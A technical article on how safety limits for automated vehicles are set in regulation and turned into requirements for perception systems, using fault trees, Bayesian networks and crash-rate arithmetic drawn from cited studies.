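time to collision = v / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2

where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts and another 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At 30 km/h the result is 0.94 seconds, or just under 8 m. A car that hits someone who stepped out 10 m ahead has broken this rule, however good its average. But the rule describes what the car must be capable of, and an inspector who watches it stop in 20 tests learns little about whether it would fail once in 1,000 encounters.

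Another provision forbids prioritizing the protection of occupants over that of people outside the vehicle. This restricts how engineers may design the car's decisions, but it does not set a separate limit on how many pedestrians the car may injure.

### The UN, the UK, the US and China

In June 2026 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also includes the US, China and Japan, approved the first global rules for automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft's central principle is that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a careful, competent person.

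The rules contain no death rate to go with it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the framework avoids a single performance figure and gives countries some freedom in how they apply the rules. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

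This leaves open how to recognise a competent and careful driver. A British proposal of May 2026, published as UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea. They could compare the system with a reference driver, as Waymo does, or judge whether it behaves as a careful person would be expected to. A related proposal at UNECE adds that neither approach is presumed better and that a manufacturer may combine them. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with different levels of risk, and the approval authority would have to identify the difference.

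The rules consist of two documents, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month, but the version for countries that approve vehicles is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of that version, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

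The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no numerical limit on risk. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. A car could meet one aim without meeting the other. If it were slightly safer than the average driver, it could make the roads safer but still fall short of the careful-driver standard. A car that met that standard might not make the roads any safer if its passengers would otherwise have driven carefully themselves or taken the train.

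In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can pursue a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA took part in drafting the UN rules and asked for public comment on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to decide how the draft should relate to any future American rules. China supported the UN rules, and its representative told the UNECE working group that China's national regulation is based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

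### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected that being "safer than a human driver" is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the lawyer William Widen argue that a safe vehicle must also meet legal and ethical constraints that an injury count does not capture.

One of Koopman's concerns is that total deaths can fall while the risk shifts to people who gain nothing from the technology. Suppose human drivers on certain roads kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and the automated cars that replace them kill 35 of each. Total deaths fall by 30%, from 100 to 70, so the cars would pass BMW's inequality for deaths with a safety factor of 1.4, but pedestrian deaths rise by 75%. A detector that is excellent with cars but mediocre with pedestrians could produce this result.

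The obvious fix is to apply the inequality separately to pedestrians and to other groups, such as children or cyclists. But each group has fewer injuries, which makes it harder to show that the limit is met. For example, a company may have enough data to compare all severe injuries but not severe injuries to children.

Koopman also objects that good statistics do not excuse negligent driving. If a person runs a red light and kills someone, a court does not acquit them because they had driven safely for 30 years. If a computer driver did the same, the death would count under positive risk balance alone as one of those the limit allows. Koopman and Widen think that a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and that the manufacturer should be responsible for any breach.

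A third problem is a repeated fault, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. A fleet could pass stopped school buses many times without hitting a child or raising its injury rate. But once the company knows about the fault, it can foresee and prevent the next occurrence, which is not true of most crashes. NHTSA's recall powers are consistent with this distinction, because the agency can act on a defect without showing that the car is worse than a human driver.

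Defenders of a statistical limit can reply that human drivers are often negligent, and that a victim is no better off because a court can punish the driver who hit them. This is a strong argument against using fault as the only standard. It does not justify leaving a known defect unrepaired, since developers can usually fix the defect and still keep the average risk low.

### The cost of waiting

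The best-known argument for a lenient limit comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) models US road deaths under policies that allow companies to sell automated cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It compares these policies in 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Allowing sales at 10% saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

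As a simplified example, in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, autonomous cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and do 10% of the driving would prevent 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400 deaths a year. Waiting ten years to deploy them would mean 4,000 more deaths, even if their safety and share of driving never increased. The number would be much higher if both increased and companies learned faster from cars in everyday use.

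The last condition is important because early release gains less if developers can improve the software just as quickly with simulation and a small supervised fleet. Applying the model also requires knowing that the cars are 10% safer, and a difference that small is hard to measure. A company that wrongly believes its cars are safer could release cars that kill more people than human drivers do.

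Public reaction could also reverse the benefit. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human driver had just hit, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company stopped its service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. The crash and Cruise's incomplete account of it to regulators ended a programme that might eventually have saved lives.

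Koopman and RAND disagree less than the slogans suggest. Kalra and Groves address how much safer than average the cars should be, and their result is a good reason not to require a 90% improvement. It has little bearing on whether a company should also have to protect pedestrians in particular or repair faults it knows about. Those requirements increase deaths only to the extent that they delay cars that would have reduced them. Fixing the school-bus fault took a software update, whereas waiting for nearly perfect cars could take decades. Requiring a modest average improvement, along with risk limits for vulnerable groups and a duty to fix known faults, seems easier to defend than relying on the average alone or setting a very high bar.

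### What the public demands

In surveys, people say they want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. They told some respondents that the risk came from human drivers and others that it came from self-driving vehicles. They then compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

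Being four to five times as safe means causing 75% to 80% fewer deaths, which is close to the standard in one of the policies that Kalra and Groves found would lead to more deaths. A government that followed public opinion might therefore increase road deaths, if RAND's assumptions hold.

People may want autonomous vehicles to do more than beat the average driver partly because they overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also titled *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, studied more than 4,500 people and found that people tend to rate themselves as better drivers than average, so a car that is only somewhat better than average seems worse than their own driving. Most people cannot be much better than average. Respondents were also wary of algorithms as such, and both attitudes proved hard to change.

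Some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable. Passengers give up control, pedestrians never agreed to take part, and a company profits from the cars. People commonly expect more safety in such cases than when they choose to take a risk themselves. However, survey answers about tiny probabilities are unstable, and someone who asks for a hundredfold improvement may still get into a robotaxi that offers less. Ciuffo and colleagues advise manufacturers that they may take the low tolerance for automated crashes into account, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

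### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is ready for the road. Reviewers judge the release against several criteria rather than a single limit. These include predicted collision risk, performance in tests of urgent conflicts, compliance with traffic rules, interactions with vulnerable road users, and cybersecurity.

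The criteria combine several of the principles in the table. Predicted collision risk is a form of positive risk balance. The conflict tests use the attentive-driver model, so they are closer to the careful-driver standard. Separate criteria for traffic rules and vulnerable road users address part of Koopman's objection, because under them a good overall injury rate cannot make up for running red lights or endangering pedestrians.

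Waymo approved the software that drove past school buses and into a flooded road, and corrected both faults only after the cars were in service. The paper explains what the company evaluates but does not give the numerical thresholds for approving a release. Outsiders can therefore see that Waymo has a limit for collisions with pedestrians, but cannot check whether it is strict enough.

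## Using fault trees to set requirements for a detector

To turn a limit for the whole car into one for its pedestrian detector, engineers must account for everything else that can prevent the car from braking, and for other sensors that may find a pedestrian the detector misses. They can do this with fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

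*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to a 1961 analysis of a missile launch control system. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early Apollo calculation gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA avoided this kind of analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

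### A tree for the missed pedestrian

Engineers call the unwanted event the top event. Causes that they do not break down further are basic events, and everything in between is an intermediate event. A gate connects each top or intermediate event to its causes. Any one cause is enough to produce the event under an OR gate, while an AND gate requires all of them to be present together.

The small fault tree below covers the car passing the parked vans. The probabilities are invented, and each applies to one encounter with a pedestrian who steps out.

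- The car does not brake for the pedestrian (OR)
  - The pedestrian is missing from the world model (AND)
    - The camera channel misses the pedestrian (OR)
      - The camera detector misses the pedestrian: 0.01
      - The camera is dead: 0.0001
    - The lidar channel misses the pedestrian (OR)
      - The lidar detector misses the pedestrian: 0.02
      - The lidar is dead: 0.0001
  - The planner decides not to brake for a pedestrian in the world model: 0.0001
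  - The brakes do not respond: 0.000001

Each gate has its own probability rule:

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the AND rule becomes P(A) × P(B). The camera channel then misses the pedestrian with probability 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099, and the lidar channel with probability 0.020098. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.0002 that the pedestrian is missing from the world model.

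In larger trees, analysts usually look for the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, with none to spare. To find them, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events are left, then removes any combination that contains a smaller one. This tree has six:

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Failures per million encounters |
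|---|---|---|
| Both detectors miss | 0.01 × 0.02 | 200 |
| Planner decides not to brake | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Camera dead, lidar detector misses | 0.0001 × 0.02 | 2 |
| Lidar dead, camera detector misses | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1 |
| Brakes do not respond | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Both sensors dead | 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The cut sets add up to about 304 failures per million encounters. This sum is slightly too high because it counts an encounter twice if two cut sets occur in it, but here the error is less than 0.1 per million. One or two cut sets often account for most of the total. In Jahanian's example of an industrial safety system, one of the seven minimal cut sets, the simultaneous failure of two valves, contributes about 95% of the total probability.

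Perfect brakes would reduce the total in the table only from 304 to 303, whereas a camera detector that never missed anyone would reduce it to 103. Engineers call the ratio of the old total to the new one, here about 3, the risk reduction worth of the camera detector's misses. A planner that never made this mistake would reduce the total to 204. But each planner mistake is more dangerous than a camera miss, because nothing backs up the planner, while the lidar channel finds 98% of the pedestrians that the camera misses.

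Engineers can also work backward through the tree to set requirements. Suppose the limit is 150 failures per million encounters. The team might allow 40 for the planner and 10 for dead sensors and brakes, which leaves 100 for both detectors missing the same pedestrian. If the lidar detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the camera detector may miss at most 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.5%, half its present rate. The team could instead require fewer misses from the lidar detector and allow more from the camera detector, depending on which is cheaper to improve.

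Some designs use a voting gate, which requires a certain number of inputs to agree. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. After allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' miss probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as many encounters. This reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

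### Why software errors had no probabilities

Engineers usually calculate the probability that a hardware component has failed by multiplying its failure rate by the average time a failure goes undetected. For example, suppose a camera fails once in 100,000 hours on average and runs a self-test every 20 hours. A failure would go undetected for 10 hours on average, so the probability that the camera is dead at a given moment is 10 / 100,000, the 0.0001 used in the tree.

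Software does not wear out, and a program given the same input in the same internal state produces the same output, so a bug is a design mistake that is present from the start. Engineers have traditionally tried to find and fix such mistakes without estimating how often they will cause a failure.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes failures from the development errors that can cause them. Failure conditions that could kill several people must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. For errors in requirements, design and implementation, the guidance instead relies on "development assurance", a planned process of finding and correcting mistakes that becomes stricter as the possible consequences become worse. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical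 software and 26 for the least critical category that has any. Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) work in a similar way for cars.

Other engineers do assign probabilities to software failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues include software errors among the events that a fault tree may contain. NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), a report for the US nuclear regulator, describes an expert panel that agreed that software failure is basically deterministic, but that nobody can account for all the variables that determine when it happens. The panel therefore thought it reasonable to describe software failure with probabilities and include it in reliability models. The report found no consensus on how to calculate those probabilities.

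### A detector's misses as a basic event

The panel's reasoning applies well to learned detectors, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues. A trained detector that no longer learns is deterministic, but the scenes in front of it vary. Its failure probability is therefore

P(miss) = Σ P(x) × m(x)

where P(x) is the probability of encountering scene x, and m(x) is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian in that scene and 0 if it does not.

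Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian in dark clothes against a low sun and detects all others. Its misses are not random, but if 1% of encounters are of this kind, it misses 1% of pedestrians, and 0.01 is a meaningful probability to put in the fault tree. Like any recall figure, this probability holds only for a particular mix of conditions, so the basic event needs a description of those conditions alongside it.

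The planner's probability of 0.0001 is much less trustworthy, since the planner might fail because of a single flawed rule that nobody has noticed. Leveson and Thomas object to assigning probabilities to software failures because of this kind of design mistake.

### NASA's sign detector

Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, works through an example from aviation. While an aircraft taxis, a system uses a camera and a neural network to detect no-entry signs and warn the pilots before they enter a restricted area. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so losing this warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours.

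The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. Its possible causes include hardware failures and insufficient performance of the sign detector. Pai deliberately departs from standard aviation practice by including the detector's insufficient performance as a basic event, but leaves out errors in the conventional software, as that practice requires.

An earlier safety assessment allowed 0.0004 missed signs per flight. Since an average flight involves two signs, Pai halves this to 0.0002. Pai states the result per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs gives a limit per sign, which is how the rest of the calculation uses it.

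The system judges each sign from 12 images and has to detect it from no more than 85 m away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to capture the images. Twelve images in that time would be about ten a second.

The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

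P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1 or less. The sum then works out as follows:

| Images missed out of 12 | Probability if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 0.0000502 |

The total is about 0.00005, a quarter of the 0.0002 limit. The probability reaches that limit when p is about 0.124, which Pai treats as the highest tolerable miss rate per image. The requirement of 0.1 leaves some margin.

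Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by 12. This figure works better as a warning level than as a strict limit, because a detector that exactly meets the 0.1 requirement would still exceed it in about 11% of sets by missing three or more images (a ratio of at least 0.25).

The team then needs enough test images to show that the detector meets the requirement. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

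number of samples ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

ε is the largest acceptable error in the measured miss rate, and δ is an upper bound on the probability that the error exceeds ε. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The required sample size is then 7.601 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 images. If the detector misses 10% of those images, the team can be at least 99.9% confident that the true miss rate is between 8.8% and 11.2%.

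The bound holds for any distribution of errors, so it is pessimistic. Pai notes that a normal approximation could require fewer samples. For a miss rate near 10%, the approximation gives about 6,800 images. Under either method, halving the acceptable error in the estimate quadruples the number of images required.

### How a detector that misses one image in ten can pass

A recall of 90% per image can meet the limit because the system does not have to rely on any single image. At that recall, the network misses an average of 1.2 images out of 12, and the system loses the sign only if the network misses at least 7. The probability that it misses seven particular images and detects the other five is 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 in 100 million. There are 792 ways to choose the seven images, which gives the 0.0000468 in the table. If the system had only one image of each sign, it would need a recall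 of 99.98% to meet the same limit.

The confirmation rule also affects how good the network must be. The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if the rule required seven. A lower threshold makes it easier for the system to confirm a sign that does not exist. Pai leaves such false alarms to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

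A car has less time to detect a pedestrian. At 30 km/h, it travels 10 m in the 1.2 seconds the aircraft has to take its 12 images, and on a dry road it should respond when the pedestrian is 10.5 m away. Suppose the car can wait for only three images and brakes if its detector finds the pedestrian in at least two. At the same miss rate of 10% per image, it fails to brake for 2.8% of pedestrians, 140 times the limit in Pai's example. To meet that limit, the detector could miss the pedestrian in only about 0.8% of images. A requirement for recall per image is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the number of images and the rule for combining them.

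All these results assume that the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Twelve images of the same sign taken in just over a second look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in the first will probably miss it in the second. A network that missed every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others would meet the 0.1 requirement but miss signs 500 times as often as the limit allows.

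Pai defends the independence assumption by saying that it serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must verify with realistic image sequences. Such a test would catch the faulty network, because it would fail the separate requirement to miss no more than 0.0002 of signs. Good recall per image is therefore no substitute for testing whole sequences. The 26,393 samples must also be independent, so a team that recorded 12 images of each of 2,200 signs would have about the right number of images but far too few independent samples.

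### Graded and conditional causes

In an ordinary fault tree, each event either happens or does not, which describes many triggering conditions poorly. Low sun, for example, makes a camera less reliable but does not make it miss every pedestrian.

Engineers can represent some of this within a tree. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) notes that ISO 21448 recommends cause tree analysis, an adaptation of fault trees, alongside STPA. The paper also draws on component fault and deficiency trees, which Zeller proposed in 2022 to cover hardware faults and functional insufficiencies together. In such a tree, a triggering condition is a basic event that activates a sensor's insufficiency. Suppose low sun is present in 5% of encounters, and the camera detector misses 10% of pedestrians in those encounters. The combination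 contributes 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, half of the detector's miss rate in the tree for the parked vans, so low sun deserves the team's attention.

A causal Bayesian network can represent more complicated relationships than a fault tree can. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. An item can have more than two states, and one cause can affect several others. Gansch and colleagues, from Bosch and two German research institutes, compare such a network with a fault tree for a perception system with two sensors, using invented data meant to be realistic.

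In the fault tree, the four triggering conditions are independent. Small objects and occlusion (partial hiding of the object) affect the first sensor, while dense traffic and distance affect the second. In the network, dense traffic also makes occlusion more likely, so it affects both sensors. The network also has three grades of occlusion, and its gates no longer give certain outcomes. If both sensors miss an object, the combined system misses it 95% of the time, and if only one does, the system misses it once in 10,000 cases.

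The network's tables give a miss rate of about 24 per million in light traffic with no occlusion. In dense traffic with the object largely hidden, the rate is about 757 per million, or 32 times as high.

The two models also differ on which conditions matter. In the fault tree, the risk reduction worth of dense traffic is infinite, meaning that without dense traffic the system would never miss anything. This happens because the tree reduces each condition to yes or no, which leaves dense traffic as the only condition in which the second sensor can fail. In the network, removing dense traffic reduces the miss rate by a factor of 3.6, which is more believable.

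The causal arrows can also prevent a bad design decision. In another of the paper's examples, a camera-based detector performs better in bright scenes, which occur mostly in sunny weather, when detection is easier anyway. An engineer who looked only at the correlation between brightness and misses might brighten every image, which would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

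However, a network can require many probabilities. An item with four direct causes, each with three states, needs probabilities for 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and some of those will be too rare to measure well. Gansch and colleagues propose that experts draw the arrows and that data be used to fill in the tables, but they have not yet tried this on a real perception system. If the experts omit an arrow, the network treats two related causes as unrelated, much as a fault tree would. A simple tree is probably the better choice for a first requirement, but a network is worth the effort where one condition clearly affects several components.

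### Causes outside the tree

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It covers one top event and only the causes the analyst considers realistic. The tree for the parked vans omits the case where the software detects a pedestrian but discards the detection when she walks behind an obstacle. If this happened in 500 of every million encounters, the car would fail to brake about 804 times per million, but the calculated figure would still be 304. More accurate figures for the listed causes would not reveal the error. Before relying on the total, teams therefore need methods such as STPA, which can find hazards in which no component has failed.

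The fault tree also assumes that the two detectors fail independently, which has to be shown separately. The largest entry in the cut-set table, 200 failures per million, comes from multiplying the two detectors' miss rates. If the lidar detector missed everyone that the camera detector missed, the correct entry would be 10,000 per million. Both figures are consistent with the same two miss rates, so choosing between them requires data on which pedestrians each detector misses. The FAA's guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. Under that rule, the team would have to count the camera and lidar detectors as one until it had evidence that they miss different pedestrians.

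## Converting a crash-rate target into a permitted perception error rate

A crash requires both a perception error and a situation in which the error matters. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) points out that most errors therefore cause no crash, so a perception system can be allowed to fail more often than the car is allowed to crash. How much more often depends on how frequently such situations occur.

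### The pedestrian between the vans

In symbols, the equation that Werling and colleagues use at BMW for brief events is

r = s × b × c × i

Here r is the number of injuries per hour that one kind of scenario causes, and s is how many times an hour the scenario occurs. The other three are probabilities: b that the car behaves hazardously, c that a collision follows, and i that the collision injures someone. An engineer who has a limit for r can rearrange the equation to find the permitted failure probability:

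b = r / (s × c × i)

Suppose the company allows one injury in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ an hour) from pedestrians who step out between parked vans. The car meets such a pedestrian once every 100 hours. If it fails to brake, it hits the person half the time, because some people jump back, and a fifth of the collisions cause an injury serious enough to count. Then

b = 0.00000001 / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.00001

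The permitted failure rate is one in 100,000 encounters. At that rate, the car would fail once in 10 million hours of driving, and one failure in ten would injure someone.

A car that brakes correctly 99.9% of the time fails in 100 of every 100,000 encounters, which is 100 times the permitted rate. It would injure someone every million hours.

The answer is only as good as the assumed values. This table changes them one at a time and then together:

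| Change to the example | Permitted failures per million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Someone steps out every 10 hours | 1 |
| Every failure to brake causes a collision | 5 |
| Injury probability of 0.6, as for an older pedestrian | 3.3 |
| All three changes | 0.17 |

The limit of 10 failures per million encounters applies to the whole car. The fault tree for the parked vans came to about 304 failures per million, 30 times the limit. Better detectors alone could not meet the limit, because the planner's mistakes account for 100 of those failures. If the team allowed 5 failures per million for the planner and the hardware together, 5 would remain for pedestrians whom both the camera and the lidar miss. Assuming that the two detectors fail independently and the lidar detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the camera detector could miss at most 0.000005 / 0.02 = 0.025%, or one pedestrian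 in 4,000.

Werling and colleagues estimate the frequency of a scenario from customer fleet data, the collision probability from simple formulas or simulation, and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations. Rough values are enough for a first pass, which sets b to 1, as if the car never reacted. They could accept the falling tree at this stage because, even with no reaction, it adds 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries an hour, which is 0.4% of the human rate in their example.

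In the scenario where a stopped car partly blocks the lane, the automated car meets the obstacle every 50 hours. If it does not react, it always crashes, and a tenth of those crashes kill someone. The same test therefore gives two deaths per 1,000 hours, so the car has to react. Werling and colleagues allow this scenario one death in a billion hours, which gives the limit mentioned earlier of one failure in two million encounters. They conclude that the design needs redundancy. If the car brakes whenever two of its three sensors detect the obstacle, and the sensors fail independently, each sensor may miss about one such obstacle in 2,400.

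Engineers have to repeat the calculation for each level of injury and keep the strictest result. They also have to divide the total limit among all the scenarios. In BMW's example with a safety factor of 2, the pedestrian scenario's 10⁻⁸ would use up about 13% of the limit for severe injuries. Werling and colleagues treat these shares as provisional and move them between scenarios when the car turns out to handle some better than others.

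### Situations that last

When a car follows a truck along a motorway, there is no single encounter to count. It could fail to brake, or even accelerate, at any moment. For such continuous situations the equation becomes

r = f × h × c × i

where f is the share of driving time that the car spends in the situation and h is the number of hazardous behaviours per hour while it is there.

Suppose a car spends half its time following another vehicle, 40% of its failures lead to a collision and 5% of the collisions injure someone. With the same budget of 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour,

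h = 0.00000001 / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.000001

The car is allowed to behave hazardously at most once in a million hours of following. This limit is a rate per hour, whereas the pedestrian limit is a probability per encounter, so a team cannot compare the two directly. Werling and colleagues set a safety requirement for every continuous hazard, because the car spends so much of its time exposed to it.

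At ten frames a second, a million hours contain 36 billion frames. The detector can miss the truck in more than one of them and still meet the target, because a single missed frame seldom changes what the car does. The limit on the car's behaviour therefore has to be converted into a limit on missed frames, and studies that do this differently reach very different answers.

### When the factors rise together

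Both equations can understate the risk if one circumstance affects several factors, as Werling and colleagues warn. Higher speed, for example, leaves the detector less time and makes the collision worse.

Suppose 10% of the encounters with pedestrians happen on a faster street. The car fails in 91 of every million encounters there and in one per million elsewhere, so its average is exactly the permitted 10. A failure leads to an injury with probability 0.28 on the faster street and 0.08 elsewhere, which averages 0.1, as before. The equation with these averages gives 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour. Calculating each street separately gives

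0.01 × (0.1 × 0.000091 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.000001 × 0.08) = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸

The car causes 2.6 times as many injuries as the budget allows, even though every average in the original calculation is correct. For such cases, Werling and colleagues suggest using pessimistic values or splitting the scenario into smaller ones, which here would mean one for each street.

### How often a motorway makes a miss matter

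Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye published an early model of this kind in 2022. They multiplied the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a traffic situation where such an error would cause a collision. They did this separately for errors that understate the danger, such as misses, and errors that overstate it, such as false alarms, then added the results.

Their example covers cars following one another on German motorways. It leaves out false alarms, because one that made a car brake hard at 130 km/h for a full second would cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind were less than 20 m away. For misses, they counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was closing in on it and could reach it within five seconds. Drone footage of human drivers gave them these frequencies:

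| Speed | Share of driving time | Chance of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All speeds | 100% | | 19.9% |

A severe miss, meaning one that could lead to a collision with severe or fatal injuries, therefore has a 19.9% chance of mattering. (In one place Oboril and colleagues give the factor as 0.176, but that is the value for the middle speed range. Their results use 0.199.) For a target of one severe crash per million hours, the permitted rate of severe misses is

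0.000001 / 0.199 = 0.000005 an hour

The permitted rate is one severe miss per 200,000 hours, five times the target crash rate of one per million hours. For comparison, a calculation from German accident statistics puts the rate for human drivers on motorways at about one severe accident per 130,000 hours. Matching that rate would allow one severe miss per 26,000 hours.

Oboril and colleagues then calculated a crash rate from the error rate of PointPillars, an academic lidar detector with a recall of about 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft, it had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. They report this as 12.1 errors per second, but 17 frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 an hour. Multiplying that rate by 0.199 implies a severe crash every 0.4 hours, or about 25 minutes.

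Nearly all of the detector's errors were harmless. Even if the recordings had contained only one object per frame, a recall of 90% would have meant about 2,500 misses in the 25,200 frames, and only 17 misses were severe. But the detector still exceeded the permitted rate by a factor of more than two million. The masking effect of traffic is real, but far too small for a detector of this quality to meet the permitted rate on its own.

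The 25-minute figure rests on simplifications, so it doesn't predict how often a real car would crash. Oboril and colleagues point out that an actual vehicle would combine several sensors. The recordings also lacked object speeds, so they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They also treated each frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses, rather than the 17 frames they spanned, would give a crash every 2.3 hours.

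The 19.9% is also open to question, though its error probably goes the other way. It is a share of all driving time, including time on an empty road, but a detector can miss a vehicle only when one is present. If a vehicle is close enough ahead to detect during half of the driving time, all the dangerous situations fall in that half, so a miss has about a 40% chance of mattering. The permitted rate then halves to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is a small change by the standards of this field.

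### Counting only dangerous runs of misses

A car's safety case is about crashes, but the evidence for its detector is errors on test images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for connecting the two, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). The template counts only hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it.

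For each pattern, the analyst multiplies upper limits on how often the scenario occurs, the probability of the error sequence in that scenario, and the probability that the sequence ends in a crash. Of these, a better detector lowers the second. The analyst splits that factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and works out how many single-frame errors make up a dangerous sequence. The analyst then adds the limits for all patterns and an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers to get a limit for the detector.

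Salay and colleagues suggest basing that allowance on a list of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could be a starting point if automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. That assumption is optimistic, since an automated car could mistake a poster for a pedestrian, which a person would be unlikely to do.

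Salay and colleagues' case study covers one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car and its PointPillars detector stops detecting it. The moving car travels at up to 40 km/h and receives ten frames a second. A tracker retains the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash is therefore possible only if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames of the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

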